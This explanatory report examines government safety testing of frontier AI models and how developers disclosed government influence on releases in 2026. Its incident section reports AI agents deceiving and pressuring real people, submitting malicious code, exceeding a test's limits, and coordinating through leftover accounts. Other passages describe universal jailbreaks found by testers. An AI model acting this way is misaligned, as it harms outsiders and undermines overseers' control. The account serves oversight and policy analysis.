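| 32-step attack on a simulated company network | No success | 1 success in 10 attempts |

The margins of error are wide. The percentages in the first row are consistent with a set of only 21 tasks, of which GPT-5.5 solved 19 and GPT-5.4 solved 15. The network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and the best model succeeded in three of ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 30% would succeed at most once in ten attempts about 15% of the time, so these runs can't reliably distinguish GPT-5.5 from the best model. The scores may also be too low, because performance was still improving when the model reached UK AISI's compute limit.

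UK AISI concluded that GPT-5.5 might be able to attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once it was inside them. However, UK AISI's simulation had no active defenders, and the model failed a separate test involving an industrial control system. The finding was useful, but OpenAI had already rated its two previous models High for hacking and planned safeguards for GPT-5.5 on the same basis. GPT-5.5 completed 14 of 15 scenarios in OpenAI's own simulations, and Irregular, a private security laboratory, also found it to be a stronger hacker than GPT-5.4. The government results supported OpenAI's rating and gave the company no reason to change it.

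The safeguard test gave OpenAI more to act on. UK AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, and it worked on every malicious hacking query OpenAI supplied, including during long tasks with tool use. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not check the final version because the copy it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI reported that the launch version blocked all the serious jailbreaks that its separate outside testers had found and verified, but that doesn't establish whether UK AISI's jailbreak still worked.

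The test led to changes in the safeguards, but OpenAI launched the model before the people who had found the flaw could confirm that the changes worked. Repeating the existing attack would have shown whether the changes stopped it. That narrow check would have been a stronger reason for a short delay than a general request for more time.

### Fable 5: what a clean result can show

Government testers also took part in the thousands of hours of attacks on Fable 5's safeguards before its launch in June 2026. Anthropic has not said how many of those hours came from government testers. None of the testers found a universal jailbreak, whereas six hours had been enough to find one for GPT-5.5. The comparison is rough because the two models had different safeguards and testers, but it suggests that Fable's protections were much harder to defeat in general.

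Amazon's researchers nevertheless found a narrower way around them within days of the launch, which shows how little a clean test can rule out.

The pre-launch testing is not known to have changed the release. Anthropic added the new classifier because of Amazon's report, and CAISI tested the stronger safeguards afterwards. That later testing was useful, and OpenAI and UK AISI did not manage to complete the same step for GPT-5.5.

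### When Mythos 5 acted against real people

In late July 2026, a UK AISI test produced a result nobody had been looking for. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, staff were comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models in 122 runs. The AI agents had to complete hacking challenges, such as retrieving protected data from a simulated network. The testers had switched off the developers' hacking classifiers and given the agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would.

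In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the simulation, directed at real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos runs were affected.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created false identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. One agent left messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left. UK AISI found no evidence that this caused harm. The activity began on July 25, but staff discovered it only on July 28, when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. They stopped every run within an hour of discovering it.

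The test conditions made this behaviour more likely. Some agents had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible within its limits, and nobody had told them not to involve outsiders. But in other runs an agent misbehaved even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

Another possible excuse is that the model thought the people were part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026*, recreated the test in a simulated setting to examine this. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were not real. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar problems, though less prominently. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important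 evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Anthropic already knew that its models could cross limits during tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that on July 30 the company had reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after an outside evaluator's test environment was misconfigured. The sustained deception of real people was a more serious discovery. UK AISI wrote that it had never seen such risks appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

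The best-documented changes after the incident were to testing, not to the availability of Mythos 5. UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and introduced tighter internet controls and live monitoring. It had resumed most of the work by the start of October, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic investigated the model separately. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), UK AISI reported that newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said they were being tested, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

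### CAISI's budget and its missing reports

CAISI has few resources for this work. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Its leadership has also changed repeatedly. According to Axios in May, Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, lasted four days as director before officials reportedly pushed him out. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. By November the head of NIST was also running the centre, which the administration had renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

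CAISI can borrow experts from richer agencies, so the government could test an important model more thoroughly than CAISI's own budget would allow. But its small staff can't study every release closely, and frequent changes of director make it harder to build the long working relationships that helped testers at Anthropic.

The public has also stopped seeing CAISI's results. On June 9, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report, which named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials responsible. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, telling the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's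 AI agenda.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross and another White House official on June 30 to let CAISI resume publishing. He argued in his letter that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Budd relied on press reports, so his letter does not prove that officials ordered CAISI to stop. The Associated Press found in November that CAISI had stopped publishing. DualChem came out in October, but Scale announced it, and it is a test that has been run on many models, not a report of CAISI's findings about one of them.

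There may be good reasons to withhold some results. A detailed account of a jailbreak could help attackers, and a published test soon loses its value because developers can train for it. Neither reason requires withholding everything. UK AISI disclosed its July incident within a week, including its own mistakes, and OpenAI described a serious jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in one paragraph without explaining how to do it.

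CAISI can still tell a developer what it found, but the halt means that outsiders usually learn of a finding only if the developer mentions it, and that other companies can't check whether their models have the same flaw. The administration also refused to give the Protect Democracy Project key documents on the testing framework, despite an agreement the two had reached in September after a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

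CAISI's independence is also in doubt. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings, while others think that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. The former officials were anonymous and did not describe any altered result, so their account justifies asking for the evidence behind CAISI's findings, but not dismissing them.

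### The US request to test models before Britain

American and British testers had long worked together, and both examined GPT-5.5 before its launch. In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI their new models until US agencies had tested them. Politico reported the request on September 24, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The same office had also been involved in the request to limit GPT-5.6.

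A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official said the US went first "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That could be true of GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, which British testers may have received after the Americans did. But the British testers received both before launch, and holding a model back until the US review is finished could leave them no time to test it before release.

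The official's reason fits foreign customers better than foreign testers. A British bank might use a new model to search for flaws in software that American companies also rely on, and US agencies could reasonably want time to fix those flaws first. UK AISI's purpose is to find dangers and report them to the developer. But it works with versions that have no protections, and its July test had reached the open internet. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) mentions recent AI incidents as background to the request, though the official Politico quoted did not give them as a reason.

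Anthropic appears to have complied with the request. It had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, saying that only some American organisations had access and that it was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that his institute did not have the model. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI to Bloomberg. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on September 22, and counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

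If UK AISI doesn't get access to a model before release, the public launch only partly makes up for it. Its staff can use the released product and look for jailbreaks, as anyone can, but they need the developer's help to test a version without safeguards. Any flaw they find after launch will be in a product people are already using.

The effect on British testing so far is uncertain. Even with full access, UK AISI's own pause would have limited its hacking tests for most of September. It has since tested some of the strongest American models. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both Astra models, with the models' safeguards off, broke into a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. UK AISI did not state whether it had access to either Astra model before release. OpenAI had rated the first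 one Critical three months before the paper was published. UK AISI expects to test other developers' models "in the future", which suggests that its access to Anthropic's newest models was still unsettled.

Losing a second tester could matter a great deal. The GPT-5.5 system card describes government tests by both CAISI and UK AISI, but only UK AISI is described as testing the safeguards against hacking misuse. CAISI's tests covered what the model could do. If OpenAI had given the model only to CAISI, and CAISI had run the same tests, no government tester would have told the company about the universal jailbreak that UK AISI found. Developers that accept the US request could protect themselves by allowing time for both reviews before launch, or by asking US agencies to run the safeguard tests that UK AISI would have run.

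### Which findings deserve the most weight

A developer should give most weight to a flaw that its own engineers can reproduce. The agent hijacking that CAISI demonstrated in 2025 and UK AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 both exposed flaws of this kind. The company can run the attack itself, so it doesn't need to trust the testers' motives or know anything secret. When such a flaw is serious, the developer has good reason to delay release until the testers have tried to break the repaired version.

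Unexpected behaviour like that of Mythos 5 also deserves a lot of weight, even though ten runs under unusual conditions can't establish how common it is. Järviniemi and colleagues reproduced similar behaviour in simulations, which makes it much harder to dismiss as an accident of one badly designed test. The sensible response is to investigate at once and limit unsupervised use in similar conditions, without necessarily withdrawing the model from everyone.

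Capability scores matter most when they contradict the developer's own rating. If UK AISI had found that GPT-5.5 could break into well-defended networks, OpenAI would have had to reconsider whether the model was below its Critical threshold. Scores that match the company's own test results reassure outsiders but give the company little reason to change its plans.

Secret intelligence is the hardest kind of evidence to weigh. It is the knowledge that government is most likely to have and companies are most likely to lack, but no published case shows it improving a release decision. A developer could reasonably accept a short delay on an official's word while asking for a classified briefing for a few cleared employees. If officials still offer only a conclusion after that, the developer has much less reason to keep deferring to them.

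## How developers have described government influence

Most people learn about a government finding only if the developer mentions it. In June and July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published six main documents about the releases in which the US government had intervened. Anthropic issued a statement on the day of the order and a longer post when the controls ended. OpenAI announced its limited launch in a post on June 26 and published the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) the same day. On July 9, it announced the general release in *GPT‑5.6* (2026) and published an updated system card.

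The table compares the companies' answers to six questions in all of these documents except the updated card. "Not stated" means the company did not address the question in that document.

| | Anthropic, June 12 | Anthropic, June 30 | OpenAI post, June 26 | OpenAI preview card, June 26 | OpenAI release notice, July 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who asked?** | "The US government"; no agency named | "The US government"; no agency named as the source of the order | The US government; no office named | Same as the post | Not stated |
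| **On what legal basis?** | An export-control directive citing "national security authorities" | Export controls | None; OpenAI calls it a request | Same as the post | Not stated |
| **For what reason?** | The letter gave no details; Anthropic believed the reason was a jailbreak | Officials had learned of Amazon's report | No government reason; OpenAI mentions its own uncertainty about test results | Not stated | Not stated |
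| **What changed?** | Both models went offline for everyone | A new classifier, four commitments and the return of access | A small group of partners got the models first | Same as the post | The preview ended; no change linked to the government |
| **Did the developer agree?** | No; it complied but disagreed | It welcomed the outcome but still considered the jailbreak minor | It accepted a short-term step and opposed a long-term default | Not stated | Not stated |
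| **What would it have done otherwise?** | Kept both models online, by implication | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Both companies told customers promptly that the government had intervened, but neither named the body responsible. Only Anthropic's first statement makes clear what the company would have done without the intervention.

### Anthropic's two statements

Anthropic published its first statement within hours of receiving the order and made clear that it had not chosen the shutdown. It gave the time the letter arrived, explained that the order covered foreign nationals everywhere, including its own employees, and said why it had to shut out all its customers. It also disagreed that a narrow jailbreak should lead to the recall of a widely used product.

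However, Anthropic left out the phone calls before the order, in which officials had pressed it to withdraw the models. A reader would probably assume that the order came without warning. The company again went straight from Amazon's report to the order in its June 30 timeline. This omission is the most serious gap in the two statements, because the administration's main complaint was about Anthropic's behaviour during those calls. The company may have wanted to keep the talks private while it was trying to get its models back, but the public then heard about the calls mostly from anonymous sources.

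Anthropic also called the letter a directive to suspend access. Strictly, the letter required a licence, which officials would normally have refused. Anthropic did not mention that it could apply for one.

Anthropic's description of the jailbreak became less favourable to the company between its two statements. On June 12 it wrote that it had seen the technique identify "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". On June 30 it named Amazon as the source of the report and added that in one case Fable had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, which is a step closer to an attack than finding the flaw. Anthropic still concluded that the jailbreak was minor, but people who read only the first statement got a milder account of it. When it published that statement, Anthropic had already reviewed what it believed was the report behind the order, though it had had little time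 to study it.

Anthropic's tone changed even more than the facts did. On June 12 it called the order "a misunderstanding" and said the process had not been fair or transparent. On June 30 it described a "constructive resolution" and listed the government offices it had worked with over the previous ten weeks. It no longer directly criticised the order, but it still asked for "strong regulation" that would apply equally to all leading developers, and for a "durable, transparent process" for government involvement in releases.

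Anthropic may have used a softer tone partly because Commerce Secretary Lutnick could still restore the controls if the company broke its commitments. Its post presented those commitments as existing work and "new proposals", and did not mention Lutnick's conditions. Both descriptions can be true, since a company can offer something that an official then makes a condition. But if Anthropic holds back its next model for government tests, readers of the post would think it was keeping a voluntary promise, while readers of the letter would think it was trying to avoid another order.

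Anthropic also did not say whether it would have built the new classifier without the order. It considered the reported behaviour low-risk, but wrote that "even so" it had moved quickly to block it, working closely with the government. A company that routinely fixes jailbreaks might have done something similar anyway, or might have decided that blocking this one was not worth the extra false alarms. A programmer whose harmless request Fable now refuses can't tell whether the refusal reflects Anthropic's judgement about safety or what it had to do to get the model back.

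### The objection OpenAI left out of its system card

OpenAI explained the government's role in one paragraph of its June 26 post. In the first four sentences, OpenAI wrote that it believed in broad access, had shown officials the models in advance, was starting with a small group at their request, and would keep testing during the preview. In the last three, it objected to the arrangement becoming the "long-term default" and explained why it had agreed this time.

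The preview system card repeats the first four sentences word for word and omits the rest. OpenAI published both documents on the same day, so it did not add the objection to the post later.

A system card reports what a model can do and how its developer has limited the danger, so there is a reasonable case for leaving out an argument about government policy, which doesn't help anyone judge either. But the omitted sentences also included OpenAI's reason for agreeing, which was to get the models to more people sooner. OpenAI did not say that officials had convinced it of a danger. Someone who reads only the card could easily conclude that OpenAI limited the launch because it shared the government's concern. Researchers who later study how the company made its safety decisions are more likely to consult the card than the announcement.

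OpenAI's own reviewers may not have been ready to approve a general launch in June, in which case the government's request delayed the launch only slightly. In the card, the company wrote that its internal review had found the safeguards sufficient "for the preview period". In the July card, it wrote that they were sufficient for general availability. OpenAI also said on June 26 that human testers would spend two more weeks attacking the models before the wider launch, as Roytburg and Nolan reported. The general release came 13 days later.

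But the reviewers may have assessed only a preview because officials had already asked for one. Altman told his staff on June 24 that the release would be staggered because the government had asked for it, according to The Information, which supports this reading. In the post, OpenAI gave the limits of its own tests as a second reason for a phased release. The two explanations are compatible, but without knowing the launch date OpenAI had originally planned, nobody outside the company can say how much each mattered.

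### "Shared with the government" or approved by it

OpenAI gave three descriptions of how it chose the first users of GPT-5.6:

- **Notification.** In its post and its system card, the company wrote that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government".
- **Consultation.** It told Roytburg and Nolan that it shared names and the government gave feedback.
- **Approval.** In a memo to staff on June 25, Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", The Information reported.

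The difference matters when an official objects to a customer. Suppose OpenAI proposes giving a Dutch bank access and an official worries about the bank's security. If OpenAI only has to notify the government, the bank gets access anyway. If it has to consult, it listens to the objection and then decides. If it needs approval, the bank has to wait. None of the three descriptions shows whether officials ever objected to a proposed customer, or whether OpenAI ever gave access to one despite an objection.

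If officials approved every customer, OpenAI must have shared the customers' names with them, so its public wording was not false. But that wording described the least important part of the process. "Feedback" better describes the officials' role, although feedback can amount to approval if the company removes every name that officials dislike.

The evidence favours approval. Altman had no obvious reason to exaggerate the government's role to his own employees, who would have to explain the arrangement to customers. Roytburg and Nolan also cite OpenAI as saying that the government had approved the first users, in the same article that mentions feedback. Quartz (2026) adds little because it repeats the phrase from the same memo. However, Altman wrote before the preview began and was describing what he expected. The arrangement could have become looser by the next day, and OpenAI said that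 it would expand the list the following week.

Both the company and the administration had reasons to prefer the milder wording. OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, and a government veto over each customer would have made that harder to believe. The White House later insisted that companies needed no permission. The vagueness hurt customers most. A business that OpenAI turned down in June could not tell whether the company or an official had rejected it, so it did not know whom to ask for a reason.

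### The general release of GPT-5.6

By July 9, OpenAI no longer mentioned the government in its announcement. It wrote that general availability followed "our limited preview", without saying why there had been one. It credited "expert organizations" and "trusted partners" with helping to test and strengthen the safeguards.

On the same day, Altman said in a television interview that the company had made many changes during its talks with officials. Stan reported that the government had conducted its review through CAISI, so CAISI may be one of the "expert organizations". Fortune reported that OpenAI said it had received a green light from US government leadership. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* quotes the company's earlier announcement on X, a plain statement that it was "expanding preview access globally now". People who relied on the release notice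 would not have known that the government had been involved, although the news coverage made this clear.

OpenAI can fairly answer that a product announcement is mainly about the product, and that the restrictions were over. The updated *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on July 9, is a better place to look for the changes Altman mentioned. OpenAI removed the June version's paragraph about the government's request and added a few things.

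The most important addition concerns the safeguards against hacking. OpenAI wrote that Sol's safeguards block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models, and that it was taking "a more conservative approach". It admitted that this would inconvenience some harmless users, and it let them retry blocked requests on a weaker model. It also announced further steps to restrict access for high-risk organisations and in high-risk countries. Officials could plausibly have asked for these changes, especially the access restrictions, since the administration had worried about foreign access to Anthropic's models.

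But OpenAI did not link any of them to the US government, and there are other explanations. British testers were finding jailbreaks in the same period, which would also have been a good reason to tighten the safeguards. The tenfold figure compares Sol with earlier models, not the version that partners used in June, so OpenAI may have made part of the improvement before the preview.

Other figures in the two cards barely differ. On OpenAI's own test set, its monitoring system caught 81.6% of high-risk hacking content in the June card and 80.6% in the July card. Both cards report more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips for automated attacks on the safeguards, so most of that work probably came before the preview. Readers who compare the cards can see what OpenAI changed in its documents but can't tell what the government changed in the product.

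### Government findings as endorsement

Companies have also used government testers to vouch for their products. On June 30 Anthropic wrote that CAISI researchers had tested Fable's old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". This support was valuable because it came from the department that had ordered the restrictions.

Anthropic's sentence is also hard to check, because the company named no CAISI report or researcher and did not say how long the tests lasted, what kinds of attack CAISI tried or how often those attacks failed. The word "agree" suggests that the researchers accepted Anthropic's description, so "extraordinarily strong" may be the company's own wording. Some researchers' opinion is also not a formal finding by their institution. Officials had reportedly told CAISI three weeks earlier to pause its public reports, which would have made it harder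 for readers to compare Anthropic's account with CAISI's. The sentence is best treated as Anthropic's testimony about what officials thought. It may well be accurate, since a false report about the department that could restore the controls would have been very risky for Anthropic.

On June 12, Anthropic had similarly cited government testing, writing that the tests before Fable's launch showed the safeguards to be "substantially more effective" than those of any earlier model. That conclusion combines the work of two governments, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff. Readers can't tell whether the government testers reached it themselves or only supplied some of the results. Their participation shows that officials had a chance to raise concerns before the launch, but not that they approved of it.

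OpenAI's July system card gives a much less flattering account of a government test. OpenAI reported that UK AISI attacked the GPT-5.6 safeguards in several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every one, often within hours. Some of the jailbreaks worked throughout long tasks, such as finding a software flaw and writing an attack for it, and seemed to leave the model as capable as before. OpenAI wrote that it had worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks by launch, but that UK AISI expected to find more like them.

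Unlike a real attacker, the testers could read the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations, knew the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and saw immediately whether a classifier had flagged a message. An outsider would probably need much longer. Even so, OpenAI's account is more informative than Anthropic's sentence about CAISI, because OpenAI states who tested the safeguards, what access they had, what they found and what was still unresolved. The account is also more credible, since OpenAI would have gained nothing by inventing it.

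Few customers will have seen this disclosure, because it appears late in a very long document. In the release notice, OpenAI called the safeguards its "most robust" so far and warned that people would discover new jailbreaks. The warning was honest but concerned the future, so a customer would not have learned from it that a government body had already broken the safeguards in each round of testing.

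OpenAI's summary of the model's hacking ability also depends heavily on the phrase "hardened targets." OpenAI wrote in the notice that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at reliably attacking such targets on its own. UK AISI's results in the card are for easier targets. Sol completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. UK AISI judged that the model could attack at least small company networks with weak security if it was already inside and someone had told it to attack. The two descriptions are consistent, but UK AISI's is more useful to a small business with weak security.

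CAISI's part in the review is much less visible. The July card's sections on hacking and safeguards describe work by UK AISI and several private testers, but no tests by CAISI. In 2025 OpenAI said more about CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, and in April 2026 it gave CAISI's biology tests of GPT-5.5 their own section in the system card. The results of the GPT-5.6 review may be classified, or CAISI may have asked OpenAI not to publish them.

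The reported "green light" is therefore an endorsement that tells readers very little. It suggests that officials no longer wanted a delay, but doesn't explain why. They might have tested the safeguards and found them strong, seen the changes they wanted, or run out of reasons to wait.

If developers mention government findings only when they are favourable, the public will get a distorted picture even if every sentence is true. Suppose officials test the safeguards of ten models and find six strong and four weak. The public would hear only about the six, and the four weak ones would look the same as models that nobody had tested. OpenAI's report on UK AISI's jailbreaks is valuable partly because it discloses unfavourable findings.

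### The notice in Claude Opus 5's system prompt

People also ask AI models about these events, so developers have to decide what their models should answer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was trained on data collected before June 2026, so without further information it might tell a user that the suspension of Fable 5 never happened. Anthropic addressed this in the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation begins. Willison (2026) published the relevant passage on August 9.

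The notice gives the dates on which Anthropic released, suspended and restored Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and names the Commerce Department as the source of the export controls. It instructs Claude to confirm the events "accurately and matter-of-factly" and to treat the controls like any other current political topic, describing them fairly and without personal opinions. It also tells Claude to look for newer information when it can search the web.

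These instructions are sensible for a model whose maker was a party to the dispute. A user could reasonably suspect that Claude would favor Anthropic, and the notice at least instructs it not to. The notice is also clearer about which department imposed the controls than either of Anthropic's public statements.

But a fair account needs more facts than the notice supplies. The notice gives no reason for the controls and does not mention Amazon's report, the government's fear of foreign military use, the new classifier or the commitments Anthropic made before its models returned. If a user asks why the government acted, Claude has to search for an answer or refer them to Anthropic.

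The notice links only to Anthropic's statement of June 12, which contains the company's strongest criticism of the order and its earliest, mildest description of the jailbreak. A user who follows the link will read that the order was a misunderstanding, but will not learn about the exploit code that Anthropic acknowledged on June 30 or the terms on which the dispute ended. The June 30 post would have been a better choice, although it too is Anthropic's version. Also linking to a Commerce Department statement would have let users compare the two sides.

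## What a developer's account of government influence should contain

Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves how much to publish about the government's part in their releases, because no US law specifies what such an account must contain. Several standards are defensible. Technology companies faced a similar choice earlier, when officials demanded their customers' data. AI rules in California and Europe now cover part of the subject.

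### Four standards of disclosure

Full and immediate disclosure means that a developer publishes the government's request or order on the day it arrives, along with the evidence behind it and the developer's reply. The best argument for this is that outsiders can test the government's case while the decision is still open. In June, the security expert Katie Moussouris could judge the order to Anthropic because the company showed her Amazon's report. Many more researchers could have judged the order if Anthropic had published the report. Officials also have more reason to write carefully if they expect the public to read their letters. But the evidence may be a working jailbreak, and attackers would get it at the same time as everyone else.

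A developer can disclose that the government gave input and how it affected the release, but withhold the technical content. Most customers want to know who delayed a model, whether the developer had a choice and what changed. The developer can answer those questions without publishing instructions for an attack. However, readers then have to take the evidence on trust.

Delayed disclosure suits temporary dangers. The details of a software flaw can help attackers until the software's owner fixes it, but afterwards they mostly help other companies check for the same mistake. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the owner 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. A developer could likewise withhold the details of a jailbreak until a new classifier was running. But a delay with no end date can easily become permanent, and even a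 short one may leave customers uninformed when they choose a product.

The case for staying silent at officials' request is strongest when revealing the request would itself do harm. Suppose an informant tells an intelligence agency that a hostile group is using a model through one of the developer's customers. The agency asks the developer to restrict that customer quietly while it investigates. Any announcement of government involvement that week could warn the group and endanger the informant. Officials may also share more with a company they trust to keep quiet. But a developer that stays silent whenever officials ask will also help them hide their mistakes.

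For most releases, disclosing that a government influenced the release, and how, gives customers what they need at little risk. A developer should delay that disclosure only if officials explain why it would do harm now, and should stay silent indefinitely only if the law requires it.

### What companies publish about government data requests

In 2010 Google began publishing regular counts of government requests for users' data. Its reports give the number of requests from each country, the number of accounts involved and the share of cases in which Google handed over some data. Google also reports government requests to remove content, sorts the officials' reasons into categories and briefly describes selected cases. Removal requests are the closer precedent for AI releases, because they affect what the public can use.

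Stricter rules apply to reporting national security demands. Under the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, a company can report them twice a year in bands of 1,000, 500 or 250, or once a year in bands of 100. It can report different kinds of demand separately if it uses the widest bands, but must combine them if it uses the narrowest. In the more detailed reports, a company must wait 540 days before counting the first order involving a new product, so that surveillance targets don't learn that the product is no longer safe for them. Twitter sued for the right to publish exact numbers, but a federal appeals court ruled against it in 2023 after reading classified evidence.

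Reporting the number of government requests in bands would be almost useless for AI releases. A leading developer may receive only a few requests about releases in a year, and a band of 0 to 99 would not distinguish three requests from none. Customers also can't tell from a count which model the government affected.

The legal limits on secrecy are more useful to copy. When the FBI uses a national security letter to demand customer records and forbids the company to reveal the demand, a senior official must first certify that disclosure could cause harm. If the company objects, the government has 30 days to ask a court to uphold the ban. These rules do not apply when a White House office informally asks a developer to keep quiet, but the developer could still ask for a written reason and an end date before agreeing.

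Some companies also disclose when they have received no demands of a certain kind. Apple wrote in its first transparency report, in 2013, that it had never received an order under section 215 of the Patriot Act, a surveillance law. An AI developer could include a similar sentence in every system card: "No government request or order changed this release." Readers could then distinguish a release without government influence from one whose developer had not disclosed it. But a missing sentence would reveal a secret request, which would make it harder for the developer to grant officials even a short delay.

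### Release reports in California and the European Union

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report, which can be a system card, when it deploys a new frontier model. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of the law in AGORA's archive of AI laws, requires the report to give the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

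Giving other companies a model to use counts as deployment, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 on June 26, two weeks before the general release, therefore probably triggered the duty to publish a report. But the required contents don't include government requests or orders, so a developer could omit an official's request for a delay. A large developer would arguably have to mention a catastrophic-risk test by CAISI, because the test would count as the work of an outside evaluator. The duty applies only when a developer deploys a model, so Anthropic didn't need to publish a report when it shut down Fable 5.

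The law is more helpful on redactions. A developer may remove material from its report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then describe the kind of material it removed and justify the removal, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the full text for five years. Readers could then learn, for example, that a test result was removed for national security reasons, and an investigator could later compare the two versions. However, the rule covers only redactions from documents that the law requires, so it does not apply when a developer leaves an official's request out of its report from the start.

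SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal body. A confidentiality clause in a testing agreement might therefore override a duty to publish, but it is unclear whether non-binding memoranda like those of 2024 would count as contracts. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* notes that the June executive order also provides for nondisclosure protections.

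The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) comes closer to covering government influence. A developer that signs its safety chapter sends the EU AI Office a model report by the time it puts one of the most capable models on the European market. In it, the developer must explain why the remaining risks are acceptable, what would change that conclusion, and how it decided to go ahead, including whether outsiders' input informed the decision. The developer must also describe in its general safety framework whether and how outsiders, including governments, influence such decisions. The AI Office receives the full report, except for redactions that national security law requires. The public may get only a summary, and only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

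The table applies each precedent to the government's June 2026 request to OpenAI.

| Precedent | What the public gets | Would it have revealed the request? |
|---|---|---|
| **Reports on data and removal requests** | Totals by country, with some cases described | Yes, but perhaps months later and only as part of a total |
| **National security bands** | A range, such as 0 to 99 | No, because zero and one fall in the same band |
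| **SB 53** | A report at release, with redactions explained | Not necessarily; only outside evaluators' work has to appear |
| **EU code** | A summary, in some cases | To the AI Office, if the request informed the decision; perhaps not to the public |

### When a false or partial account may be unlawful

SB 53 prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only California's attorney general can sue. The ban would probably cover a developer that falsely announced that government testers had found no way around its biology safeguards. It probably would not cover a false account of which office had asked for a delay, since that is not a statement about risk.

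Federal consumer law is broader. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) says it protects Americans from "unfairness and deception in their everyday lives". Under its 1983 policy on deception, a company breaks the law if a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that would affect their choices. Suppose a government order delays a launch and the developer tells business customers it needed time to add features. A customer choosing a long-term supplier would want to know that officials had intervened, so the false reason could well be deceptive.

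Saying nothing about the reason is usually safer legally, because complete silence doesn't create a false impression the way a half-truth can. For example, a developer might advertise that government experts had tested its safeguards without adding that the experts had broken them. The claim would be true, but most customers would assume the tests had gone well.

False claims of official approval can also bring civil penalties, because a rule the Commission adopted in 2024 forbids businesses from misrepresenting that a government body endorses them. A developer should therefore not write that CAISI approved a model if CAISI only tested it.

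The Commission is now investigating both main developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, it subpoenaed them in October 2026 over possible consumer protection violations, as part of an inquiry it had begun that summer. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the demands run to 50 pages for each company and cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. Investigators could use the documents they obtain to compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew. A subpoena is not a finding of wrongdoing, and there is no public sign that the inquiry concerns how the companies described government requests.

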